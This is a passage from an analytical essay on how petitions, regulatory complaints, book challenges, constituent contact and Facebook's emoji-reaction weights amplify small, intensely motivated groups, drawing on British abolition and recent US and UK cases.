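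The sugar boycott of 1791–92 is separate evidence that people cared about the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, the committee's travelling organiser, estimated that 300,000 people gave up sugar grown by slaves. Going without sugar every day took more commitment than spending a minute signing a petition, and women and children could abstain too. Some may just have been saving money, because sugar was expensive that winter.

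Calling for petitions was risky for the organisers. In 1814 they asked the public to protest against a peace treaty that let France continue its slave trade for five years. Wilberforce then warned supporters that people would take a poor response as proof that the public did not object. The appeal drew 755,000 signatures, the most yet, but it was easy to support. Even British slave owners were happy to see their French competitors lose the trade, and in Liverpool a slave owner and an abolitionist organised the town's petition together.

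### The other side's petitions

Defenders of the trade also petitioned, and most were merchants and manufacturers with money at stake. According to Discovering Bristol's *The Bristol support campaign*, planters and merchants formed a committee in Bristol in 1789. It organised three petitions, one each from merchants trading with Africa, merchants trading with the Caribbean, and manufacturers. The Society of Merchant Venturers, the city's elite trading body, sent its own. Two aldermen on the committee had supported Bristol's first abolitionist meeting a year earlier.

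When defenders of the trade tried to show popular support, the numbers were small or doubtful. A Liverpool MP claimed the backing of 10,000 inhabitants, but a correspondent in the town's press disputed the claim. The largest Liverpool petition that Drescher could find dates from 1796, has 2,320 names and never went to Parliament. Liverpool, the busiest slave-trading port in Europe, had about 78,000 people in 1801, so the signers were around 3% of the town. In 1788 an anonymous newspaper correspondent reported a Manchester counter-petition with 4,580 names, but did not respond when an opponent challenged him to list them.

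In 1789, eight Birmingham manufacturers with an interest in the slave trade had the constables call a public meeting to raise a counter-petition. So many residents came that the meeting had to move to a hotel, where they voted to support the town's earlier petition for abolition and thanked Wilberforce.

Opponents also attacked the abolitionists' signatures. Banastre Tarleton, MP for Liverpool, complained that the 1792 petitions included the names of schoolboys and people who did not exist. He was probably right about some of them, but he singled out less than 2% of the petitions, and one of his targets, Edinburgh, had removed schoolboys' names before sending its petition.

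Most of the trade's defenders didn't need a petition to be heard. They could give evidence to parliamentary committees, as the Bristol planter James Tobin did, and insist on more witnesses before any vote. The abolitionists had to spend money and time on each inquiry. The slave interest kept winning even though it gathered very few signatures and its amplification ratio may have been well below 1.

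### Fifteen years of votes

Discovering Bristol lists most of the votes below, although it dates the first two decisions a year too early.

| Year | Question before the Commons | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1791 | Abolish the trade | 88 | 163 |
| 1792 | Abolish it gradually | 230 | 85 |
| 1793 | Stop supplying slaves to foreign countries | 29 | 31 |
| 1795 | Abolish the trade by 1796 | 57 | 78 |
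| 1796 | Abolish it by 1797 | 70 | 74 |
| 1807 | Abolish it | 283 | 16 |

In 1792, days after the flood of petitions, the Commons voted to abolish the trade gradually. Wilberforce had moved for immediate abolition, but the minister Henry Dundas inserted the word "gradual", which let wavering members satisfy the petitioners without ending the trade. The Commons later chose 1796 as the final date. The House of Lords, whose members did not face election, decided to hear its own evidence and postponed the matter to the next session. In 1793 it heard witnesses on only five days.

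Most signers could not vote against an MP who ignored them. Manchester had no MP of its own until 1832, so the 10,639 people who signed there could not directly threaten anyone's seat, while Liverpool and Bristol elected two MPs each. Plymouth had two MPs for 20,000 people, but only a few hundred freemen elected them. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* describes the petitions as a way for people without a vote to communicate with Parliament, but an MP who wanted to keep his seat had good reason to give a few hundred voters more weight than several thousand signers.

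Attendance was also low. Of the 558 members of the Commons, only 60 voted in 1793 and 144 in 1796. Wilberforce complained after the 1796 defeat that enough of his supporters to win the vote had been at the opera. Many MPs agreed with the petitioners but did not care very much, while the merchants' allies cared enough to attend.

The size of the campaign eventually counted against it. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) rebelled in 1791, France executed its king in January 1793, and Britain was at war with France within weeks. Petitions from hundreds of thousands of ordinary people now looked to many MPs like the start of a revolution. The abolitionists had recruited heavily among political radicals, which made this easier to believe. Popular campaigning collapsed in 1793, and the London committee did not meet between 1797 and 1804.

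When the committee revived, it avoided mass petitions. In 1806 it asked selected supporters to write to their MPs individually and to make sure the letters did not look prompted. That spring the government introduced a bill against supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which passed its last Commons vote by 35 to 13. The planters' allies realised the bill's importance too late. The following year Parliament abolished the British trade altogether.

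The trade survived 519 petitions and ended in a year when the committee did not call for any. Some historians still think public opinion played a large part, because abolition became an issue in several contests at the 1806 general election and some members had promised their voters to support it. Jones thinks they exaggerate, and points out that the committee prompted much of what looked spontaneous. The earlier petitions probably had a slower effect, by making the trade hard to defend in public. By 1807, a government that wanted to end the trade for its own reasons could expect little trouble from voters.

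### Emancipation

The campaign against slavery itself began in 1823 and reached its height after the Reform Act of 1832. The act gave seats to Manchester and other large towns and votes to more of the middle class, so petitioners could now unseat an MP. Abolitionists asked every candidate to pledge support for immediate emancipation and published a list of 217 they recommended. Around 200 sympathetic members won seats. The number of MPs tied to the West India interest, the lobby of Caribbean planters and merchants, halved to about 20.

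Enslaved people could not sign the petitions. A rebellion in Jamaica that began just after Christmas 1831 did more than any other event to bring their situation to the British public's attention. Fourteen white people and 540 slaves died. White colonists then blamed missionaries for the rebellion and wrecked their chapels. The missionaries sailed home to tell their congregations, and religious petitioning surged. The rebels had reached Parliament indirectly, through British churchgoers who were angry partly about the treatment of fellow Christians.

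Planters still had good access to the Lords. In April 1832 Lord Harewood presented one petition from the West India interest, and the House appointed a committee of inquiry. In less than three weeks, abolitionists collected 135,346 names against the inquiry.

In May 1833 the government proposed lending slave owners £15 million. Its plan freed children under six but required everyone else to work for their existing masters for twelve more years as "apprentices". Women organised a petition against the plan and gathered 187,157 signatures in ten days. By the time the bill became law that August, Parliament had cut the apprenticeship to seven years at most and replaced the loan with a gift of £20 million to the owners. This was about 40% of the government's annual spending, or around £25 for each of the some 800,000 people enslaved in the colonies.

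### Why the owners received the money

Strength of feeling is a poor explanation for the compensation paid to slave owners. The owners felt strongly, but the commissioners divided the money by the market value of the people each claimant owned, regardless of how strongly the claimant felt. If Parliament had been responding to how much people cared, or how much they stood to lose, the enslaved would have had the strongest claim.

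Nicholas Draper's *The Price of Emancipation* (2010) emphasizes property in explaining why slave owners were compensated. Parliament had treated slaves as lawful property for generations, and many people who hated slavery still thought the state should not take property without paying. Ownership had also spread well beyond the great planters, to widows, clergymen and creditors all over Britain. Michael Taylor's *The Interest* (2020) places more emphasis on political power, and describes a well-connected lobby that delayed emancipation for a decade and then set its price for accepting it.

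Twenty MPs alone could not have forced the payment through the Commons, which counts against the simplest version of Taylor's explanation. But the bill also had to pass the Lords, and the colonial assemblies, which slave owners controlled, would have to carry it out. The abolitionist leaders in London acted as if the owners could still block it. Jones recounts that they were ready to accept compensation to be sure of emancipation, but then met 339 delegates from local societies who were not. "People's principles are the greatest nuisances in life," said Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the cause in the Commons.

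The delegates' resistance also weakens an explanation based only on property, because it shows that respect for owners' claims was far from universal. In 1789, Clarkson had already published a letter from an anonymous Liverpool correspondent, who argued that if the planters wanted compensation, Africa could demand it from them for the misery they had caused. Property rights explain how the commissioners divided the money, but the owners' political power better explains why Parliament considered only the owners' losses.

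Buxton tried to hold back half of the money until the apprenticeship ended, but failed. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman later estimated that the £20 million covered about half of the market value of the enslaved, and that the apprentices' compulsory labour would have covered most of the rest if the apprenticeship had run its full term. On that estimate, Parliament intended the enslaved to contribute nearly as much to their owners' compensation through labour as British taxpayers did in money. The apprenticeship ended early, in 1838, after abolitionists petitioned again.

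## Regulators and libraries that receive complaints

Parliament and Congress could leave petitions unanswered for years, but modern regulators and school districts usually have to process the complaints they receive. Many follow written rules about what a complaint must show. Under such rules, one complaint may be enough to start a review, and the result may be the same even if thousands of people complain.

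### 24,500 complaints about a dance

On 5 September 2020 the dance troupe Diversity performed a routine about the events of that year on Britain's Got Talent, a family talent show on ITV. In one scene a white dancer dressed as a US police officer knelt over the troupe's leader, Ashley Banjo, a reference to George Floyd's death. Within 12 days Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, had received about 24,500 complaints. Some complainants thought violence and racism were unsuitable themes for a family audience. Others thought the routine was racist towards white people, encouraged violence against the police or supported Black Lives Matter as a political organisation.

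Ofcom's *Britain’s Got Talent* (2020) explains why the regulator did not investigate. It considered the complaints under four rules of its Broadcasting Code.

| Rule | What broadcasters must do | Why Ofcom saw nothing to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Protect children from unsuitable material through scheduling | The routine had no graphic images or offensive language, and its references to violence were highly stylised |
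| 2.3 | Make sure that context justifies potentially offensive material | Viewers of a variety show would expect some acts about current issues, and the central message was unity |
| 2.4 | Avoid glamorising violence in a way likely to encourage copying | The confrontations with police were limited and symbolic |
| 5.5 | Stay impartial on political controversies | The routine did not back any particular political aims of Black Lives Matter organisations |

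The number of complaints did not affect any of these assessments. The same reasoning would have applied if 24 people had raised the same four concerns. But Ofcom said it published a full explanation because of the high number of complaints and the publicity.

Ofcom's decision does not include an audience figure. If five million people watched, an assumed figure, and each complaint came from a different viewer, 99.5% of the audience did not complain. Some complainants may have seen only a clip or read about the routine in the news, which would make the share of silent viewers higher. But silent viewers could have loved the performance, disliked it mildly or been out of the room. Ofcom did not treat their silence as approval. It relied on its own judgement of what viewers would expect, pointing out that other acts in the series had covered climate change and plastic waste, and it cited no survey.

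Ofcom also received messages of support, but did not report how many. A complaint line is designed to record objections, unlike a petition, which can be for or against something. Viewers who were glad to see a dance about racism on prime-time television had little reason to contact the regulator.

### One organisation and 240,000 complaints

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters, received fewer than 350 indecency complaints in each of 2000 and 2001. The total rose to about 14,000 in 2002 and 240,000 in 2003. The FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, described "a dramatic rise in public concern and outrage", according to an article in the trade magazine Mediaweek quoted by Shea (2004) in *98.8% of FCC Complaints are from a single evil organization*.

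Powell apparently did not know who had sent the complaints. Current's *Nice Above Fold* reports that Mediaweek had obtained an unreleased FCC estimate attributing 99.8% of the 2003 total to one campaign group, the Parents Television Council. Everyone else sent about 480 complaints, not many more than in 2000 or 2001, so almost the entire rise came from the group's supporters.

For 2004, Current gives the same share up to October, while the political blog Crooks and Liars (2004) gives 99.9%. Both figures come from Mediaweek's reporting and appear to leave out complaints about Janet Jackson's Super Bowl performance that February.

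TVWeek's *PTC E-Mails Generate Results* (2004) reports that the council had 24 employees, some of whom monitored prime-time television. When its executives objected to a programme, they e-mailed almost a million members, who could then complain. The complaints were presumably genuine in that real people chose to send them. The council used e-mail to mobilise people, as the antislavery petitioners had used canvassers, but at much lower cost.

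Mediaweek's percentage does not show how many members took part or how often each complained. If the group is defined as the council's million members, it made up about 0.3% of Americans and sent nearly all the complaints, an amplification ratio of roughly 290. Many non-members probably shared their views, so the ratio for everyone who objected to indecency on television would be much lower.

Later totals rose and fell with the council's campaigns. In January 2005 it asked members to protest about an episode of the CBS drama Without a Trace. More than 138,000 of that quarter's 157,016 complaints arrived that month, according to Next TV's *Broadcast Complaints Down, FCC Says*. In July the FCC logged 23,547 complaints. The council's website claimed all but five of them, according to Next TV's *PTC Drives Spike In Smut Gripes*. The FCC received only 922 in September.

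Filing so many complaints won the council some cases but not others. TVWeek reports that the council got most of the credit for a record $1.183 million fine against Fox and its affiliates in October 2004. The FCC also granted the council's appeal over the 2003 Golden Globe Awards, overruling its own Enforcement Bureau, which had denied the original complaints. But in January 2005 the commission rejected 36 of the council's complaints at once, about programmes including The Simpsons and Friends, according to Next TV's *FCC Denies Three-Dozen Smut Complaints*. Concerned Women for America, a conservative campaign group, published a protest that council members had sent thousands of complaints "only to have their complaints ignored or denied".

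Formally, the commission decided each case by the legal definition of indecency, and one complaint could bring a programme before it as well as 10,000 could. But the totals may have encouraged commissioners to enforce the rules more strictly, since Powell cited them as evidence of public outrage. If so, the council influenced enforcement in general more than the result for any particular episode.

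### Eleven people and their helpers

Many American school districts let people ask for a book's removal by submitting a form, known as a challenge. For The Washington Post's *Just 11 people filed most U.S. school book challenges last year* (2023), reporters asked 153 districts for every challenge from the 2021–22 school year. More than 100 districts in 37 states supplied 1,065 challenges. The eleven people who had each filed at least ten, including one man who had filed 92, accounted for 60% of the total.

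According to the Post, the eleven were 6% of all challengers, which implies a total of only about 180. On average, the eleven filed about 58 challenges each and everyone else filed two or three. The article also refers to 499 challengers who identified themselves as parents, group members and so on. If the 6% is right, 499 must be a count of forms rather than people, since it is far more than 180. The reporters approached only districts already known to have received challenges, so the figures do not show how common challenges were across the country.

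Some of the eleven worked alone, including Michelle Teague in North Carolina, who read all 24 of the books she challenged from cover to cover. Others had help, such as Jennifer Pippin in Indian River County, Florida, who led a group of 20 volunteers from Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' organisation. The volunteers each spent five to ten hours a week searching the school library catalogue for words such as "incest" and "rape". Pippin filed every challenge under her own name, which she said protected the others from harassment. The district received 68 challenges that year, and 251 more were pending the next year.

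Pippin's group shows why it is hard to merge repeat complaints accurately. A district would find 68 objections if it counted forms and one objector if it counted names, although about 20 people had done the work. The Post's headline figure of 11 people has the same weakness as a count of names, since Pippin told the newspaper that in many districts one or two people filed on behalf of a larger group.

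A small number of filers does not mean that few people agree with them. In a poll by the Post and the health research organisation KFF, about 70% of adults thought it inappropriate for teachers to discuss trans identity with children in kindergarten through fifth grade. This result makes it risky to assume that the filers were a tiny fringe, but it does not establish majority support for the challenges, because opposing a classroom discussion is different from wanting a book removed from a high school library.

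A later analysis by The Washington Post (2023) found that officials returned 49% of the challenged books to the shelves, restricted 17% and permanently removed 16%. Most challenges therefore failed to remove a book, but at the average rate someone who filed 92 would still get about 15 removed, even if reviewers ignored how often the same name appeared. Jennifer Petersen of Spotsylvania County, Virginia, filed 71 challenges, and her district removed at least 35 of the books, well above the average rate. Librarians also complained that employees spent months defending titles, so challenges took staff time whatever the outcome.

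Many districts did not follow the orderly process assumed in the Post's figures. School Library Journal's *PEN America Releases Latest Public Schools Book Ban Report* reports an estimate by PEN America, a free-expression group, that only 4% of the books banned in 2021–22 went through the recommended review procedures. PEN counts books as banned even if schools removed them only while investigating a complaint. In districts that did this, a challenge alone could make a book temporarily unavailable.

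### When officials file the complaints

More recent figures show much less activity by individual parents. The American Library Association's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026) attributes 92% of book challenges in 2025 to organised groups and people in authority, up from 72% in 2024. The 2025 figure comprises three groups: school and library boards or administrators (40%), elected officials and government (31%), and pressure groups (21%). Parents made about 3% of challenges and library patrons 1%. American Libraries' *ALA Releases State of America's Libraries 2026 Report* (2026) puts the combined share of groups and officials at 35% for 2023.

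These percentages seem to count books, not complainants. The association recorded 487 attempts to censor a total of about 8,600 titles, and 7,884 titles is 92% of that total. An official who submits a list of 500 books therefore counts 500 times as much as a parent who objects to one. NPR's *The American Library Association has released its list of the most challenged* (2026) gives the parents' share more precisely as 2.7%, or about 230 titles. If each of those parents objected to a single book, parents made nearly half of the 487 attempts. Their true share of attempts may be far lower, but "3% of challenges" does not mean that 3% of complainants were parents.

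The association also relies on news stories and reports from library workers, and it campaigns against removals. A board that removes hundreds of books is more likely to make the news than a parent who complains privately to a librarian.

The two sides disagree about whether organised complaints represent the public. In Education Week's *Book Challenges Are Still Near All-Time Highs, New Data Show* (2026), Amelia Aldred of the library association said that lists compiled by pressure groups later turn up as challenges at school board meetings, and that this is not a grassroots movement. Karen England, who founded one of the groups, Take Back the Classroom, called that "disingenuous" and said parents are free to ignore the information her group gives them. Her point would apply equally to the women who carried antislavery petitions from door to door, and so would the case against reading the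 resulting total as a headcount.

Complaints from officials differ from others because officials can often enforce their own objections. In spring 2025 Florida's attorney general and education commissioner sent Hillsborough County's schools a list of dozens of books they considered pornographic. The superintendent removed 55. Walker reports in *Florida again leads U.S. in book bans in 2024-25* that other Florida districts responded too. Orange County removed 13 of the listed books, including six it had previously reviewed and decided to keep. Under Florida law, citizens can complain and local boards review, but here a letter from the state had more effect than the completed reviews.

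State law has also changed the effect a complaint can have. PEN America counted 11,982 bans in the 2025–26 school year, 95% of them in Texas and Florida. In 72% of the districts it tracked, it linked bans to state legislation. Its total is not comparable with the library association's 5,668 removals for 2025 because only PEN counts temporary removals, as Los Angeles Times' *Nearly 12,000 school book bans in a year, a record high* (2026) explains.

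One Texas law does count people. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas schools banned more than 8,000 books, report says* (2026), a district must set up a library advisory council if 50 parents or the parents of 10% of its students petition for one, whichever is smaller. One parent cannot reach the threshold by signing 50 times. But 50 parents are a very small minority in a district with 50,000 students, and the rule gives no weight to people who don't want a council.

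Some districts now ask AI systems which books to remove. Fox 7 Austin reported that records obtained by the Texas Freedom to Read Project, which opposes the bans, show these systems repeatedly recommending a book's removal because other districts had banned it. A few complainants in one county could therefore influence decisions in places where nobody had complained.

### What politicians think their constituents want

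Legislators have no code or review form for handling mail from constituents, so its effect depends on what they conclude from it. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 survey responses from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked what percentage of people in the politician's district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles", and compared the answers with district opinion in a national survey, which had 56,200 respondents in 2014.

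In the table, the last two columns show how many percentage points politicians of each party erred in the conservative direction.

| Policy (2014) | Actual support | Politicians' average estimate | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | 32 | 42 |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% | 13 | 26 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | 6 | 15 |
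| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | 2 | 15 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | 6 | 13 |
| Let police question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | 8 | 18 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | −3 | 13 |

Politicians knew roughly which districts were more liberal, but most overestimated how conservative the districts were. The results were similar for incumbents, for winners and in competitive districts. The overall pattern also held when the estimates were compared with the opinions of people who voted, so politicians were not simply ignoring nonvoters.

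Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear more from conservatives. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 50% of the people in districts with a Republican member of Congress but 62% of those who had contacted their member. In Democratic districts, the figures were 36% and 40%. These amplification ratios, about 1.2 and 1.1, are much smaller than those for petitions or indecency complaints.

These party imbalances are too small to produce the largest errors by themselves. If every Republican opposed background checks and everyone else supported them, a politician who mistook the people who wrote in for the whole district would underestimate support by 12 points in a Republican district and 4 in a Democratic one. The actual errors were 42 and 32 points. Unequal contact could explain more of the error if the people who write are also unusual within their own party, as they probably are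 on guns. Broockman and Skovron cite a survey in which 46% of gun owners in the National Rifle Association had contacted an official about gun policy, compared with 12% of people who did not own a gun.

Other evidence is mixed. Broockman and Skovron found larger errors in places where more of the contact came from Republicans, and neither the contact gap nor the same pattern of error appeared in surveys from earlier decades. But their contact figures are for Congress, not state legislatures, and they call the explanation tentative. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) found the same conservative bias among 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. According to the researchers' summary in The Conversation, *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative than they really are*, right-wing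 citizens in those countries were no more politically active than left-wing ones. *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* (Pereira, 2021), however, attributes part of the bias to some groups speaking up more than others. Unequal contact probably contributes to the error, at least on issues as well organised as guns, but it is unlikely to be the main cause everywhere.

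Better information seems to help. Broockman and Skovron describe an experiment by Butler and Nickerson in which legislators who received polling results from their districts voted more in line with local opinion.

### Harms that no survey asks about

Complaints can raise a problem that nobody had anticipated, while polls can correct a misleading impression from complaints only on questions that somebody thought to ask. Four teachers in Washington state challenged To Kill a Mockingbird, Harper Lee's novel about racism in the American South, after Black students complained that reading it was painful. A survey about the reading list might not have included a question about that. If it had, and the school had few Black students, their answers would hardly have changed the average.

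This is a good reason to read complaints but a much weaker reason to count them. The first student to explain why a book hurts gives the school most of the information, as the first report of a damaged tree does for a parks department. Further complaints help show how many people have the same problem, but only if they come from different people who decided independently to write. An e-mail to a million members removes that independence. Ofcom kept most of the benefit of the Diversity complaints by grouping 24,500 messages into a few distinct concerns and answering each on its merits.

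Even a careful reader of complaints learns only about people who complain. The Washington teachers did not get what they wanted, since the novel can still be taught, but the students at least had adults willing to file a form for them. Students identified themselves as the source of two of the 1,065 challenges that the Post collected.

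## Facebook's extra weight for emotional reactions

Ofcom's staff could read viewers' objections before deciding whether to act. Facebook's engineers had billions of clicks a day to process, so they used a points system that for several years counted an emotional reaction to a post as worth several likes. Most of what outsiders know about this system comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to American regulators and Congress in 2021.

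### Five likes for a reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 it counted each of them as five likes when it ranked posts, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on the documents. Choosing a reaction took one more step than clicking "like", so engineers reasoned that the post had made a stronger impression. Facebook also had a business reason, because people were posting and talking to each other less, and posts that drew many reactions tended to keep them engaged. In public the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

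With this rule, Facebook tried to measure strength of feeling by effort, and other companies have used similar reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff from several platforms thought higher-effort actions, such as a reaction instead of a like, were better signs that a user would keep coming back. But an extra tap takes far less effort than collecting signatures door to door, and wanting to return to an app is different from caring about a moral question.

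In early 2018 Facebook built the weights into a new measure called "meaningful social interactions". Metz lists the points in a CNN article, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*: 1 for a like, 5 for a reaction or a share without added text, 15 for replying to an event invitation, and 30 for a comment of at least about five different words. Facebook could multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

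The company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who gave the feedback than about its type. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the document did not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

At least one employee asked whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts and fewer agreeable ones (Nieman Lab, 2021).

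### From five to zero

Facebook reduced the weights in stages. The last two columns of the table show the weighted totals for a post with 100 angry reactions and a post with 400 likes.

| Date | Angry | Love | Post with 100 angry reactions | Post with 400 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 400 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 | 400 | 400 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 150 | 400 |
| From about September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 400 |

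Under the first weights, the angry post scores higher, although the other post got four times as many clicks. If 500 different people made these clicks, the 100 who reacted angrily were 20% of the people but supplied 56% of the points, an amplification ratio of about 2.8. Some of them may have been promoting a post they hated, whereas people who complain to a regulator at least push in the direction they want.

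For each user, Facebook estimated how likely that person was to like a post, share it and so on, and then combined the estimates using weights. The table adds up past clicks instead, so it shows which kinds of response carried more weight but does not reproduce anyone's feed. Points also depended on how close the person responding was to the author. If all 100 angry people were strangers to the author, the multiplier of 0.3 would cut their 500 points to 150.

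Comments could outweigh both kinds of click. At 30 points each, 20 furious comments between friends would be worth 600 points, more than the 100 angry faces. So even after Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, opponents could still promote a post by arguing underneath it.

The last step took more than a year of internal debate. Staff proposed lower weights for some reactions in July 2019, but the company hesitated to treat one emotion as worth less than another. "The voice of caution won out," an employee later wrote. A year later, according to Metz, staff choosing between 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction asked the communications team which would be more "externally defendable", so the final number was partly a public relations decision.

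### What the company found

Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, low-quality political news, "toxic" political posts and anti-vaccine content. Wow and haha reactions also appeared more often on toxic content and misinformation. Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers.

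Merrill and Oremus don't give percentages for these findings, which makes them hard to interpret. Even if angry reactions were several times as common on misinformation as on other posts, most of the posts that drew anger could still be accurate. For example, a true report of a massacre might draw as many angry reactions as a hoax about one.

Publishers and politicians also appear to have adapted to the new system. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone. Their complaints also concerned the whole change, especially its rewards for comments and shares, so they are weak evidence about the angry reaction specifically.

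*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests how rewarding comments could have had this effect. More extreme users are more likely to comment, and they tend to read more extreme and sometimes lower-quality material, so giving comments extra weight makes that material more visible. The study infers this from engagement patterns and does not test the ranking system directly.

After Facebook set the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. Activity on the site did not change. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the improvement, and Facebook made other changes at about the same time, including raising the weight for love and ignoring single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Some of the improvement may be due to those changes.

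The result for activity is less surprising given how rare angry reactions were. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes, so angry reactions made up about 0.6% of these three types of click. Still, if removing their weight did not reduce activity, the business case for rewarding them was weak.

### Whether the coverage was unfair to Facebook

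Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline encouraged readers to think Facebook had singled out anger, when love, haha, wow and sad had the same weight. Wolfe (2021) made the same criticism in Reason, in *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait*, and stressed that people clicked "love" about 25 times as often as "angry". At five points each, a week of love reactions at the 2020 rate would be worth 55 billion points, and a week of angry reactions about 2 billion.

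The critics are right that Facebook gave anger and love the same weight, but equal weights can affect different posts very differently. Wedding photos gain from the extra points for love, while accusations against politicians gain from the points for anger. Someone who clicks "love" has almost certainly enjoyed the post, so it makes sense to show them more like it, but this makes much less sense for someone who clicks "angry".

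Techdirt also says that the 2018 cut from five points to four applied only to anger, and that Facebook therefore recognised the problem quickly. This is probably a misreading, because Metz reports that all the reactions still had the same weight in December 2019.

### What an angry face can mean

Suppose someone posts a video of a police officer beating a man. Facebook records the same reaction from a viewer who clicks the angry face because of the beating and from one who clicks it because he thinks the person who posted the video is trying to smear the police.

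More clicks do not solve this. Under the first weights, 100 people angry at the officer produce 500 points, and so do 50 people angry at the officer and 50 angry at the person who posted the video. Changing the weight does not help either, because any weight applies equally to both kinds of anger. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, added to the confusion by telling a user that the angry face could express dislike. At the time, clicking it would have led Facebook to show that user more posts like the one they disliked.

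The company's researchers later tried to separate kinds of anger because they found a single "angered" label too broad. In *Affective Signals in a Social Media Recommender System*, Dwivedi-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined constructive anger as a response to content that is angering but informative, valuable or good for society, and destructive anger as a response to unproductive or unhealthy content. Paid annotators then labelled about 820,000 posts, with five people looking at each.

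The annotators agreed less often about the two kinds of anger than about most other feelings. Users' angry reactions were also only weakly correlated with the annotators' labels (0.14 to 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match). The team left both anger labels out of its final model for a different reason. It had assumed that a user who liked an inspiring post felt inspired, but it could not assume that liking an angering post meant the user was angry.

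Even reliable labels would not show what an angry person is angry about. Annotators have to judge whether the content is valuable, and people who disagree about a moral cause will also disagree about the value of posts that support it. The researchers also asked how a post would make people in general feel, because five annotators were too few to represent individual users. If they had asked typical Bostonians in 1835 how an abolitionist pamphlet would make people feel, the answer might well have been destructive anger.

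### How an unpopular moral message would have fared

The invented population from earlier had five reformers, 15 committed defenders of the status quo and 80 mild opponents of reform. Suppose each side publishes a post. The reformers and defenders click "love" on their own side's post and "angry" on the other's, and the mild opponents scroll past both.

| Weights | Reformers' post | Defenders' post |
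|---|---|---|
| Love 5, angry 5 (2017) | 100 | 100 |
| Love 2, angry 0 (late 2020) | 10 | 30 |
| Love 2, angry −1 (assumed penalty) | −5 | 25 |

Both posts get the same score under the 2017 weights, even though the defenders outnumber the reformers three to one. The reformers' post scores 100 points, 75 of which come from its 15 opponents. If these opponents had complained to a regulator, their complaints would have counted against the reformers, but on Facebook their reactions help spread the reformers' message. A harmless post with 60 likes would rank below the reformers' post.

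When angry reactions count for zero, each side gets points only from its own supporters, and the reformers' post falls behind both the defenders' post and the harmless one. A penalty for anger lets opponents push the reformers' post down. The early rule would therefore probably have amplified a small group's unpopular moral message, whether its cause was good or terrible, if the message made enough people angry. A message that people found merely dull or mildly disagreeable would have gained nothing.

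BuzzFeed had a similar experience in 2018, when its post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. Jonah Peretti, the company's chief executive, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content because their other work had trouble getting attention.

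That pressure could hurt a moral minority even while the minority gained attention. The reformers need to persuade some of the 80 mild opponents, and the posts that most enrage the 15 defenders may persuade few people. Being noticed by many more people is also unpleasant if most of them are furious.

All of this is inferred from the weights. The findings journalists have reported from the leaked documents classify posts by misinformation, toxicity and quality. They do not compare small moral movements' reach before and after the changes, or separate supporters' anger from opponents'. One employee did point out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues list a document titled "Auditing Integrity Systems To Make Sure We Don't Hurt Racial Justice", but the title alone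 doesn't show how such movements fared.

### What Meta says now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that it would publish the main types of signals and predictions behind the feed. The list in its online Transparency Center includes how likely a user is to react to a post, and Meta says there that it uses predictions of an angry reaction to reduce the post's distribution. An angry reaction has gone from counting as five likes to counting against a post, although Meta doesn't disclose the size of the penalty.

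Meta still predicts comments and shares, so a post that starts an angry argument could lose points for angry reactions but gain some for the comments. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, gives other examples of predictions, such as whether a user will scroll past a post. It gives no weights and doesn't mention angry reactions, but it covers only some of the important predictions, so the omission doesn't mean that Meta has dropped the penalty.

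Facebook's decisions about how to rank whole categories of content may have mattered more to moral campaigners than the weight it gave emoji reactions. Cunningham and colleagues describe how, in 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations and concluded that ranking changes had substantially reduced the visibility of news. In January 2025, Meta ended its policy of ranking news and political content lower.

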